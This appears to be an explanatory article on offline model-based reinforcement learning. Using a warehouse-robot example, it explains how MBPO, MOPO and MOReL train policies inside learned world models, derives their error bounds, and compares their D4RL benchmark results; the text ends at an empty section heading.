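# Offline model-based reinforcement learning: training a policy inside a world model learned from fixed data

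## What is offline reinforcement learning, and what does a learned world model add?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, and a numerical reward measures its success. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded experience, without interacting with the real environment during training. In the model-based version, the developer first uses the dataset to train a world model, usually a set of neural networks that predict what follows a given action. The agent then practises inside that model.

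Suppose a rule required developers to fix their real data before training. Could a developer still train an agent by trial and error inside a model learned from that data? An outside inspector might want such a rule because a fixed dataset stays the same while it is examined, whereas an agent acting in the world keeps producing new data. A regulator might also hope the rule would stop developers from repeatedly improving an agent on the results of its own actions. Whether it would do so depends on what counts as the agent's own experience, which requires defining some terms.

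### A robot in a warehouse

A warehouse robot carries parcels from shelves to a packing station, and its owner has logged several thousand trips. The state at each moment consists of the robot's position, its battery charge and whether it holds a parcel. The robot takes an action, such as driving forward or turning. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, say 1 when the parcel reaches the station and 0 at every other step. A trip ends at delivery. Each entry in the log, called a transition, contains the state, the action, the reward and the next state.

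A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the field's central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving open how it should behave. The behavior policy is whatever produced the data, which could be human drivers or an old hand-written controller that steered the robot on the recorded trips.

The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The shorter aisle therefore gives the robot a slightly higher return. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count, so a robot at a distant shelf would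 gain nothing by setting off.

A value function gives the expected return from a state when the robot follows a particular policy. Its close relative Q(s, a) gives the expected return when the robot takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. These values obey a simple relation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the policy picks there. Many learning algorithms turn this relation into an update rule. They compute the right-hand side from a recorded transition and move the left-hand side towards it. Because the right-hand side also contains an estimate, these algorithms use one estimate to correct another, which is called bootstrapping.

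A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the rewards, the distribution of starting states and the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A robot that sees only through a camera and cannot tell two identical aisles apart faces a partially observed version of the problem, so it needs some memory of where it has been.

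### On-policy, off-policy, online, offline

On-policy and off-policy describe which policy generated the training data. An on-policy method learns only from the current policy's behavior, so the robot has to drive again after every update. An off-policy method can also use trips from other policies, including earlier versions of the one being trained. Online and offline instead describe whether new real data arrive during training.

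Off-policy learning usually needs fresh data in practice, but people often confuse it with offline learning because its name suggests otherwise. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) notes that off-policy methods store old experience in a replay buffer but keep collecting more, and that they can perform poorly without the new data.

| Kind of learning | Whose actions the policy learns from | New real data during training? |
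|---|---|---|
| On-policy, online | The current policy, in the real warehouse | Yes |
| Off-policy, online | The current policy and others, in the real warehouse | Yes |
| Offline, model-free | The behavior policy, in the log | No |
| Offline, model-based | The behavior policy, in the log, and the current policy, in the world model | No |

Only the last row matters for a rule about fixed data. With the log alone, the current policy never acts anywhere, so the learning has to be off-policy. A world model gives the current policy somewhere to act, and the resulting data are on-policy with respect to the model. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) contrasts real off-policy data with "model-generated on-policy data". Similarly, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes rollouts under the current policy as a way to shift the training data towards an on-policy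 distribution. A training run can therefore be offline with respect to the warehouse and on-policy with respect to the model, so the word "on-policy" alone doesn't make clear whether it refers to the warehouse or the model.

### Why ordinary off-policy learning fails on fixed data

Suppose every recorded trip turns left at one junction, and turning left is worth 0.8. Turning right leads to a dead end and is worth 0.1. The network that estimates Q still outputs a number for the right turn, but no data constrains it, so it could be 1.5, which is higher than the return from any delivery. A policy that picks the highest estimate will then turn right. The update for the step before the junction uses the same estimate and gives 0.99 × 1.5, or about 1.49, so the error spreads to earlier steps in the route.

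These errors can do damage even if they are not biased upwards, because the maximization selects the overestimates and passes over the underestimates. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) call the underlying problem extrapolation error and note that it can even be useful online. The robot tries the right turn, meets the dead end, and lowers its estimate using the new transition. With a fixed dataset, the robot can't collect that transition, so the estimate stays uncorrected.

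Their experiments used Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, and DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that trains a policy network and a value network together. They trained agents without access to the simulator on three datasets: all of another agent's experience from a million steps with heavy random noise in its actions, the buffer of a second agent that was learning at the same time, and a million transitions from a trained expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had gathered the data. The shared buffer gives the clearest evidence, since both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions and differed in whether their own actions had produced them. There was a large gap between them in every trial. With the expert data, the offline agent soon began choosing non-expert actions whose values it overestimated, and it failed to learn.

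The problem also occurs outside continuous robot control. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on several Atari games, using data from a single behavior policy. The algorithms did worse than both that policy and DQN (a standard value-learning method) trained online.

### Staying near the recorded actions

Model-free offline methods respond by keeping the policy close to the logged data. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), in which a generative network generates actions similar to those recorded in a given state, another network adjusts them within a small range, and the Q-network selects among the results. They proved that, for a finite, deterministic MDP, the batch-constrained form of Q-learning performs at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the data. Among later methods, BEAR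 keeps the policy's actions within the range of the recorded ones, and BRAC penalizes departures from the behavior policy.

Such a policy can still improve on the drivers who made the log. If some trips run from the dock to aisle three, and others from aisle three to the packing station, an algorithm can combine them into a full route that nobody drove. Fu and colleagues call this stitching. Behavior cloning, which trains a network to copy the recorded action in each state, cannot do this.

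Tying a policy to the recorded actions narrows the search, leaving little room to improve on the data or learn a different task. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) argue in *MOPO* that both matter, because logged data is usually suboptimal in both its states and its actions, and the developer may want the robot to do a different task from the recorded one.

### Practising in a learned model

The model-based alternative uses the log to learn how the warehouse works and lets the policy generate its own experience from there. Most methods of this kind are variations on one base procedure:

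1. Fit an ensemble of models to the log. Each is a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs a probability distribution over the next state and the reward.
2. Draw a starting state at random from the log.
3. Run the current policy in the ensemble for k steps, the rollout horizon. At each step a randomly chosen member of the ensemble supplies the next state and the reward.
4. Store these imagined transitions in a buffer of their own.
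5. Update the policy and its value estimates on that buffer, or on a mixture of imagined and recorded transitions.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

At the junction, the current policy may pick the right turn that no driver took. If the ensemble has learned from other parts of the log that walls stop the robot, it can predict that the robot will stop here too, which lowers the estimated value of turning right without a real trip. But if the ensemble wrongly predicts a clear passage, the policy will learn to take it. The model extrapolates from the log to untried actions without adding new facts about the warehouse, so the result depends on how accurate those predictions are.

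Yu and colleagues give two reasons to expect a world model to extend beyond the logged data better than a value network trained on the same data. First, nearly every entry in the warehouse log has a reward of 0, so a single entry gives a value network little to learn from, but every entry records how the robot moved, which the model can learn to predict. Second, the model is trained by ordinary supervised learning on fixed targets, whereas a bootstrapped value network is trained on targets that depend on other estimates and shift as those estimates change. Yu and colleagues treat these reasons as hypotheses and leave the full explanation to future work.

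The procedure descends from Dyna, an algorithm Richard Sutton published in 1990. Janner and colleagues describe Dyna as the special case in which the rollout is one step long. Several later methods ran long rollouts from the start of the task, where small prediction errors compound, and their developers often tested them on shortened versions of the standard tasks. Janner and colleagues moved back towards Dyna with model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones that branch off from real recorded states. The model then never has to predict more than a handful of steps in a row, even if the task lasts a thousand.

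In its original form, MBPO is an online method. Between rounds of training on imagined rollouts, the robot acts in the real environment, and the models learn from the data it collects. MBPO updates the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, using a buffer that accumulates imagined rollouts. Some of these rollouts come from slightly older versions of the policy, so the imagined data are only approximately on-policy.

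The theory behind it gives a lower bound on the real return of a policy:

real return ≥ return in the model − C, where C = 2γR(m + 2d)/(1 − γ)² + 4Rd/(1 − γ)

R is the largest possible reward, m is the model's error on states the data-collecting policy visits, and d is the distance between that policy and the new one. If a developer raises the return in the model by more than C, the real return is sure to rise. This guarantee is very weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, R = 1, and m and d both 0.01, C is about 598, but no policy can earn a return above 100. A refined bound for short rollouts is highest when the rollout length k is 0, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues justified short rollouts only after they measured how model error grows as the policy changes and found that it grows more slowly when models are trained on more data.

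The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as SAC did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. A fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit, while rollouts of 200 steps did worse than short ones. Returns in the model also tracked real returns closely, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the model's errors.

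That reassurance does not carry over to a fixed dataset. The online loop keeps d small because each new policy soon contributes real data of its own. Offline, the data are collected only once, and the policy moves further from them with every update. He (2023), in *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, likewise notes that the model cannot correct itself without exploration.

### The D4RL scale

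To compare offline methods researchers need common datasets and a common score, and most of the results in this field come from D4RL, the benchmark that Fu and colleagues built. Each task pairs a dataset, typically of about a million steps, with a simulator that serves as the real environment when the time comes to test the policy. The score is

100 × (policy's return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

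so that 0 is the level of random actions and 100 that of an expert. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 and 12,135.0, which puts a score of 50 at a return of about 5,927. Scores below 0 and above 100 are possible. The meaning of "expert" varies, too. For the running and hopping robots it is a SAC agent, for the simple mazes it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and for the kitchen tasks it is an estimate of the highest possible score.

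The datasets for the running and hopping robots come in several grades. "Random" contains the actions of an untrained policy, and "medium" contains those of one partially trained policy. "Medium-replay", which Yu and colleagues call "mixed", contains all the experience an agent gathered while training to the medium level, and "medium-expert" adds expert data to weaker data. Much of this "offline" data is therefore a by-product of online training.

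Fu and colleagues also identified a flaw in earlier evaluations. Researchers had tuned their algorithms' settings by testing policies in the simulator, which amounts to getting information from the real environment. D4RL sets aside separate tasks for tuning. Similarly, a warehouse owner who trained twenty policies offline and kept the one that drove best in the real building would be using new real data to choose a policy, even though none of those data were used in training.

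Yu and colleagues ran MBPO on twelve D4RL datasets with no further real data and set its scores beside published ones for model-free methods. These are the results for the medium and mixed data:

| Dataset | Behavior cloning | SAC | MBPO | BEAR | BRAC-v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 36.1 | −4.3 | 28.3 | 38.6 | 45.5 |
| Medium, Hopper | 29.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 47.6 | 32.3 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 6.6 | 0.9 | 12.7 | 33.2 | 81.3 |
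| Mixed, HalfCheetah | 38.4 | −2.4 | 47.3 | 36.2 | 45.9 |
| Mixed, Hopper | 11.8 | 1.9 | 49.8 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Mixed, Walker2d | 11.3 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 25.3 | 0.8 |

SAC sets the expert score of 100 when it trains online, but on these six datasets it stays close to the random policy. MBPO, which is roughly SAC with a learned model added, beats plain SAC on eleven of the twelve datasets but beats the better of BEAR and BRAC-v on only five. Its scores also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 30 points on the mixed Hopper data. MBPO does well on the mixed datasets, which are more varied, and poorly on the medium ones, where a single policy chose all the actions. Yu and colleagues suggest that the medium data gave the models too little to generalize from.

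Yu and colleagues ran two further tests that required behavior absent from the data. In the first, they took recordings of HalfCheetah running and changed the rewards to favor jumping. MBPO averaged a return of 2,971, well above the best recorded episode at 1,809, while no model-free method exceeded 1,070. In the second, they took recordings of Ant running straight ahead and changed the rewards to favor running at a 30-degree angle. MBPO averaged 14, while BRAC-v, which stays near the data, reached 2,333. Yu and colleagues had warned that a policy might exploit regions where the model is wrong, so their own method, MOPO, adds an uncertainty penalty to MBPO.

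## How do MOPO and MOReL stop a policy from exploiting model errors?

MOPO and MOReL, proposed independently in 2020, both train a policy inside a learned model but change the rewards so that the policy gains little by entering regions where the model is unreliable. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward that grows with the model's estimated error. MOReL (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead ends the imagined rollout when the policy enters such a region and gives the policy a large fixed penalty.

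MOPO proves that a policy's return in the altered model is a lower bound on its real return, and MOReL proves the same up to an error term. Both proofs assume limits on the model's error that developers can't check from the logged data alone, so the implementations use estimates instead.

### From a wrong prediction to a wrong return

At the warehouse junction, suppose the model predicts that a right turn leads into a clear passage. If the robot could really reach that passage, its policy would earn 0.95 from there. In fact the turn leads to the dead end, which is worth 0.1, so the prediction overstates the value of the next state by 0.85. Yu and colleagues write this quantity as

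G(s, a) = average V(s′) under the model − average V(s′) in the real environment

where V is the policy's real value function and s′ is the next state. G is 0 when the model is right. It is also 0 when the model is wrong about something that makes no difference to the return, such as a small error in the battery charge on a short trip.

An imagined trip contains many predictions, and a result called the telescoping lemma adds up their effects:

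return in the model − real return = γ × expected sum of γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) over an imagined rollout

To prove it, Yu and colleagues let Wⱼ be the expected return of a trip whose first j steps take place in the model and the rest in the real environment. W₀ is then the real return, and Wⱼ approaches the return in the model as j grows. The trips for Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ only at step j+1, which takes place in the real environment for Wⱼ and in the model for Wⱼ₊₁. Both trips then continue in the real environment, so Wⱼ₊₁ − Wⱼ is γʲ⁺¹ times the average G at that step. Adding these differences over all j cancels the intermediate returns and leaves the return in the model minus the real return.

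The sum is over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This makes the lemma useful offline, because a developer can generate any number of rollouts in the model without running the real robot.

If the developer could subtract γG from every reward, the return in the model would equal the real return. At the junction, the right turn's value in the model is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.94. Subtracting 0.99 × 0.85, or 0.84, leaves 0.10, the turn's real value.

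### Turning the error into a penalty

A developer cannot calculate G, because it depends on the real value function and the real dynamics. Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper limit that depends on how far the model's predictions are from reality. If no reward exceeds r_max in size, no value can exceed r_max/(1 − γ), so

|G(s, a)| ≤ r_max/(1 − γ) × D(s, a)

D is the total variation distance between the model's distribution over next states and the real one. In the convention that fits this formula, D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap.

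Total variation distance, D, ignores how far apart two states are. If the model predicts with certainty that the robot will stop at one spot, and the robot always stops a centimeter away, D is as large as if the robot had ended up in another aisle. Yu and colleagues also derive a version based on the Wasserstein distance, which treats near misses as small errors. It requires the value function to change smoothly from state to state, which a developer generally can't verify. They prefer total variation because it requires only bounded rewards.

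They then assume an error estimator u(s, a) that is never smaller than D(s, a), and define the penalized reward as

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ)

The penalty is always at least as large as γG, so a policy's return in the model under the penalized reward r̃ never exceeds its real return. A policy gains nothing by exploiting a model error, because the penalty removes at least as much reward as the error adds.

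Taken literally, this penalty is severe. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, λ is 99, so a distance of only 0.01 reduces the reward on that step by 0.99, nearly the maximum reward. The penalty can be milder in the warehouse, where the total reward for a trip is at most 1. Values there stay between 0 and 1, so λ can be as low as 0.99.

### What the penalty guarantees

Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u that a policy π can expect over an imagined rollout. Yu and colleagues' main result, Theorem 4.4, concerns the policy π̂ that earns the highest penalized return:

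real return of π̂ ≥ supremum over all policies π of [ real return of π − 2λU(π) ]

The supremum is, roughly, the largest value that any policy achieves. The proof compares π̂ with an arbitrary rival π:

1. The real return of π̂ is at least its penalized return.
2. The penalized return of π̂ is at least that of π, because π̂ has the highest one.
3. The penalized return of π equals its return in the model minus λU(π).
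4. The return of π in the model is at most λU(π) below its real return, by the telescoping lemma.

Together, these steps show that π̂ can fall short of π by at most 2λU(π).

Suppose one warehouse route has a real return of 0.90 and a total uncertainty of 0.05, and another has a return of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.30. With λ = 0.99, the theorem guarantees that π̂ earns at least 0.80 based on the first route but only 0.36 based on the second, so the overall guarantee is 0.80. π̂ might still follow the second route, which has the higher return, but the proof gives little assurance that it will.

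If the comparison policy is the behavior policy, U should be small because the model learned from that policy's trips. MOPO should then do about as well as the drivers who made the log, or better. If the comparison policy is the optimal policy, the guarantee depends on how accurate the model is along the optimal route.

### What MOPO's code subtracts

The theorem requires u to be at least as large as the true error everywhere, including for untried actions. Yu and colleagues' code estimates u with a heuristic that they acknowledge has no theoretical guarantee. Each network in the ensemble predicts a normal distribution, and MOPO measures the size of each network's standard deviation and uses the largest as u. If all the networks predict a narrow range around the wrong state, the policy receives almost no penalty for the error.

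The formula for λ no longer applies because u no longer measures the distance in the theorem. Yu and colleagues instead treated λ as a setting to tune. On the D4RL datasets, they used values from 0.5 to 5 and rollouts of 1 or 5 steps. They mostly tried four combinations of λ and rollout length and reported the one that performed best in the simulator, a kind of tuning that Fu and colleagues had criticized. For the angled-running task, they used 25-step rollouts.

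The rest of MOPO closely follows MBPO. Yu and colleagues trained seven networks and kept the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. They then updated the policy on batches of 5% recorded and 95% model-generated transitions.

They also tested whether the policy needed the 5% of recorded data in its training, using MBPO without the penalty. Removing that data made no clear difference, and training only on imagined transitions gave better results on 6 of 12 datasets. The recorded data then influenced the policy only through the learned model and the rollouts' starting states.

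The effect of removing MOPO's penalty varied by task. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, MOPO averaged a return of 6,406 with the penalty and 6,409 without it over six seeds (independent training runs with different random numbers), but the penalty reduced the spread between seeds from 429 to 35. On the mixed Walker2d data, the average was 1,916 with the penalty and 1,421 without it, but the spreads of 611 and 359, respectively, leave that gain uncertain. The penalty made a much larger difference on the jumping and angled-running tasks, where the policy had to go beyond the recorded behavior.

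### MOReL ends the rollout

Kidambi and colleagues divide all state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. Their unknown state-action detector labels a pair "known" only if the total variation distance between the model's prediction and reality is guaranteed to be at most α. They measure this distance on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is half of D. A pair that the model predicts correctly still counts as unknown if the prediction's accuracy can't be guaranteed.

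They then build a pessimistic MDP by adding a state called HALT to the learned model:

- After a known action, the policy receives the usual reward and moves to the state that the model predicts.
- After an unknown action, it moves to HALT.
- Once in HALT, it stays there and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

If the right turn at the junction is unknown, taking it sends the imagined robot immediately to HALT. Even if the model predicts a clear passage beyond the turn, the policy cannot collect any reward from it. In their theoretical analysis, Kidambi and colleagues set κ to R, the largest possible size of a reward. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the policy's return from the point it enters HALT is −100, the lowest the task allows.

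Their Theorem 1 limits the gap between the two returns in both directions:

pessimistic return ≤ real return + A + B

pessimistic return ≥ real return − A − B − H

The three terms are

- A = 2R D₀/(1 − γ), where D₀ is the distance between the estimated and real distributions of starting states
- B = 2γRα/(1 − γ)², which comes from model error on known pairs
- H = 2R/(1 − γ) × expected value of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment

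The upper limit protects against model exploitation. It doesn't contain H, so a policy's value in the pessimistic MDP can exceed its real value by at most A + B, however often the policy takes unknown actions. The drawback appears in the lower limit, which does contain H. If a good policy needs an unknown action early on, its value in the pessimistic MDP can be far below its real value. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, H is about 73 if the policy first takes an unknown action after 100 steps, but only 1.3 if it does so after 500.

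The proof uses an intermediate MDP that has the real dynamics for known pairs and sends unknown ones to HALT. Replacing the real environment with this MDP never raises a policy's return and lowers it by at most H. The proof then replaces the real dynamics with the model's. If both versions run side by side with matched randomness, they diverge with probability at most α at each step, so the chance that they have diverged by step t is at most tα. After they diverge, their rewards can differ by up to 2R per step. The discounted sum of 2R × tα gives B.

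Kidambi and colleagues also bound how far the final policy can fall short of the optimal one. If the training algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best one in the pessimistic MDP, the shortfall is at most ε + 2A + 2B + H. They show that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

### How large the error terms are

With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and α = 0.001, the model-error term is

B = 2 × 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.01² = 19.8

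The maximum return is 100, so even this very accurate model could overrate a policy by about a fifth of the maximum. With α = 0.01, B rises to 198. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so a limit of 198 rules out almost no errors. Bringing B down to 1 would require an α of about 0.00005.

B is so large because its denominator contains (1 − γ)². One factor of (1 − γ) accounts for the many steps on which an error could occur, and the other for the future reward each error could affect.

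The two theorems agree when the error is the same at every step. An α of 0.001 corresponds to D = 0.002. With λ = 99 and discount weights that sum to 100, MOPO's limit on the shortfall is 2 × 99 × 0.002 × 100 = 39.6, which is also MOReL's 2B. However, MOPO's theorem averages the uncertainty over the states a policy visits, whereas MOReL's α has to cover every known state-action pair. MOPO's guarantee can therefore be tighter for a policy that stays where the model is most accurate.

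An α of 0.001 is also very hard to reach. If the real next state is normally distributed and the model predicts the right spread, its predicted mean can be off by only about 0.25% of a standard deviation. If the real next state is fully determined, as in a simulator without random noise, any prediction with some spread is at the maximum distance from reality. The theorems therefore explain why penalizing uncertainty makes sense, but they can't be used to predict how well a trained robot will perform.

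### MOReL's code

In practice, MOReL's detector measures disagreement within an ensemble of four networks, which Kidambi and colleagues trained on the same data from different starting weights. For each state-action pair, they took the largest distance between any two predicted next states. If this exceeded a threshold, the rollout ended with a large negative reward. They based the threshold on the average disagreement over the dataset plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and tuned that multiple for each dataset. The four networks can agree on the same wrong prediction, so low disagreement doesn't provide the guarantee the theorem requires.

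MOReL trained its policies with natural policy gradient, an on-policy algorithm, so each update used imagined rollouts from the current policy. These rollouts ran for 400 or 500 steps unless the detector stopped them, compared with 1 to 5 steps in MOPO's D4RL experiments. For Ant, training used 1,000 updates with 200 rollouts each, or up to 100 million imagined steps, while the dataset contained about one million real steps.

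Kidambi and colleagues, like Yu and colleagues, used rollouts in the real environment to choose their settings, but did not train on those rollouts.

### A soft penalty or a hard stop?

Yu and colleagues argue that a soft penalty has an advantage because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar territory. Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut with three unfamiliar steps and reach a delivery worth 0.8. If MOPO subtracts a penalty of 0.05 for each of these steps, the shortcut is still worth about 0.65, so a policy trained with MOPO would take it over a familiar route worth 0.5. If MOReL's detector labels the first of those steps unknown, the imagined robot goes to HALT and never reaches the station, so a policy trained with MOReL would take the familiar route.

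A hard stop protects better than a penalty when the model predicts a large false reward. If the model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 beyond the unfamiliar steps, a total penalty of 0.15 would barely offset it. HALT removes that reward completely, as long as the detector flags those steps. But a hard stop also makes the threshold very important, because a state-action pair just above it ends the rollout while one just below it carries no penalty.

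The original papers don't establish whether MOPO's penalty or MOReL's stopping rule works better. The methods also differ in their training algorithms, rollout lengths and uncertainty estimates, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty or the stopping rule.

### The results in 2020

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets with six seeds each. Kidambi and colleagues later added MOReL results on the same tasks with three seeds. The table also gives the best score from the other methods Yu and colleagues compared.

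| Dataset | MOPO | Best other method in MOPO's comparison | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, HalfCheetah | 35.4 ± 2.5 | 30.7 (MBPO) | 25.6 |
| Random, Hopper | 11.7 ± 0.4 | 12.0 (BRAC-v) | 53.6 |
| Random, Walker2d | 13.6 ± 2.6 | 9.8 (behavior cloning) | 37.3 |
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 42.3 ± 1.6 | 45.5 (BRAC-v) | 42.1 |
| Medium, Hopper | 28.0 ± 12.4 | 47.6 (BEAR) | 95.4 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 17.8 ± 19.3 | 81.3 (BRAC-v) | 77.8 |
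| Mixed, HalfCheetah | 53.1 ± 2.0 | 47.3 (MBPO) | 40.2 |
| Mixed, Hopper | 67.5 ± 24.7 | 49.8 (MBPO) | 93.6 |
| Mixed, Walker2d | 39.0 ± 9.6 | 25.3 (BEAR) | 49.8 |
| Medium-expert, HalfCheetah | 63.3 ± 38.0 | 51.7 (BEAR) | 53.3 |
| Medium-expert, Hopper | 23.7 ± 6.0 | 111.9 (behavior cloning) | 108.7 |
| Medium-expert, Walker2d | 44.6 ± 12.9 | 66.6 (BRAC-v) | 95.6 |

In the MOPO paper's comparison, MOPO had the best mean score on 6 of the 12 datasets, including all three mixed datasets. It had the best mean on only one of the three medium-expert datasets, although Yu and colleagues describe it as the strongest method on most of them. MOPO beat unpenalized MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets, which is good evidence that the penalty usually helped.

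The exception was the medium-expert Hopper data, where adding the penalty lowered the score from 56.0 (MBPO) to 23.7 (MOPO). Both methods scored far below behavior cloning, which reached 111.9 by imitating the actions in the data, some of which were an expert's.

MOReL averaged 64.4 over the 12 datasets, compared with the 36.6 that Kidambi and colleagues list for MOPO. MOReL scored higher than MOPO on every Hopper and Walker2d dataset but lower on every HalfCheetah dataset. In Kidambi and colleagues' comparison, which left out behavior cloning, MOReL had the highest score on five datasets and CQL, a model-free method that lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions, on three.

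Yu and colleagues also tested MOPO on a simulated HIV treatment task, in which the policy chooses doses of two drugs. The data came from the first 200,000 steps of an online SAC agent. MOPO averaged a return of 13,485 over three seeds, compared with 11,709 for BEAR, but MOPO's spread of 3,901 was larger than the difference between the two averages. The best episode in the data reached 15,986, and the SAC agent reached 25,716 when it could interact with the simulator.

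Kidambi and colleagues' main experiment tested MOReL on four simulated robots with five datasets each, for a total of 20 configurations. For each robot, they partly trained a policy and then recorded about a million steps per dataset. One dataset contained only that policy's actions, and the other four also contained noisy and random actions. Over five seeds, MOReL had the best average score in 12 of the 20 configurations, compared with 5 for the next best method, a variant of BRAC. Kidambi and colleagues took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper.

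MOReL won all ten configurations for the Ant and Hopper robots, two of the five for Walker2d, and none for HalfCheetah. On the Ant dataset without added noise, it reached a return of 3,663, compared with 2,839 for the best earlier method and 1,241 for the policy that collected the data.

### What happens without the pessimistic MDP

Kidambi and colleagues tested model exploitation more directly by comparing MOReL with the same kind of training in an ordinary learned model. They used the datasets without added noise and measured each policy's real return during training. The policy trained in the ordinary model did well at first and often matched the best model-free methods. But on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred updates, while MOReL's rose almost steadily.

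This instability matters more offline than the peak scores suggest, because a developer with only the log can't test policies on the robot and keep an earlier one when performance declines. The developer would see only the return in the model and might continue training while the real performance got worse.

Kidambi and colleagues also compared MOReL's return in the pessimistic MDP with its real return during training. The two followed each other closely, and the pessimistic return never substantially exceeded the real one. This is much better than the worked bounds suggest, but the comparison covers only four simulated robots, with settings the researchers had tuned in the real environment.

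### How the methods compare now

The scores from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 70.3 for MOPO on the 12 D4RL locomotion tasks, almost twice the original figure. On the medium-expert Hopper data, MOPO's score is 81.6, up from 23.7. The newer scores evidently come from a later run, and changes in the datasets and better tuning may explain the improvement. *VIPO* (2025) also uses later MOPO scores, taken from a 2023 paper by Sun and colleagues.

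Ni and colleagues list higher averages for two later methods, 80.0 for MOBILE (introduced by Sun and colleagues) and 83.6 for VIPO. Two other successors, COMBO and RAMBO, average 66.8 and 68.9, slightly below the later run of MOPO. According to He, COMBO lowers the value of imagined state-action pairs that look unlike the recorded ones, without estimating uncertainty. RAMBO adjusts the model towards outcomes that are bad for the policy while still fitting it to the data.

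Better models account for part of the progress. When VIPO replaced MOPO's model with its own, trained to keep value estimates consistent, and left MOPO's policy training unchanged, MOPO's scores improved.

MOPO does much worse outside these locomotion tasks. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reports results on six AntMaze tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. MOPO's success rates added up to 0 out of a possible 600 over five seeds, compared with 173.4 for MOBILE and 186.5 for ROMI, the paper's own method. The newer methods therefore also failed most of the time.

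Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a stricter evaluation in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They rewrote MOPO, MOReL and COMBO and trained policies with randomly chosen settings. They then simulated a developer who could run only a limited number of real test episodes to choose among eight policies. On the six datasets outside locomotion, none of the three methods ranked above sixth out of ten or beat behavior cloning, regardless of the number of test episodes.

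Some of this weakness may come from how these methods train the policy. Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's world model with the policy training of ReBRAC, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The combination beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

Jackson and colleagues also found that MOPO and several other methods copy the rule for ending an episode from the real environment's code, so the model doesn't have to learn from the data whether a robot's fall counts as failure. Kidambi and colleagues also assume that the reward function is known. In both cases, training uses information about the environment that is not in the dataset.

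Ni and colleagues question whether a penalty is necessary. In their example, a policy chooses between two slot machines, but the dataset covers only one, which pays out half the time. A large enough penalty makes the policy always choose that machine, even if the other one pays more. Without a penalty, a policy that remembers its results can try both machines after deployment and keep playing the better one.

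Their method, NEUBAY, applies this idea to robots. It trains a policy with memory to do well on average across an ensemble of 100 models. It ends a rollout when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. Unlike HALT, ending the rollout carries no penalty, and the algorithm uses its value estimate for the rest of the return. NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the locomotion tasks, about the same as MOBILE.

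Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY left that average almost unchanged, and the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. On the four AntMaze tasks where NEUBAY had some success, even the smallest penalty reduced its average from 43.2 to 5.0. But on the medium Hopper data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues found these differences by testing the policies in the real environment, which a developer with only a fixed dataset could not do.

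## What happens when the model's uncertainty estimates are poor?

How well MOPO and MOReL protect a policy depends on how accurately they estimate the model's errors. If the estimate is too low at the warehouse junction, the policy learns to turn right into the dead end. If it is too high along a good route, the policy avoids that route. Researchers have used simulators to compare these estimates with the model's real errors, and have developed methods that rely less on the estimates.

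### Lack of data and randomness

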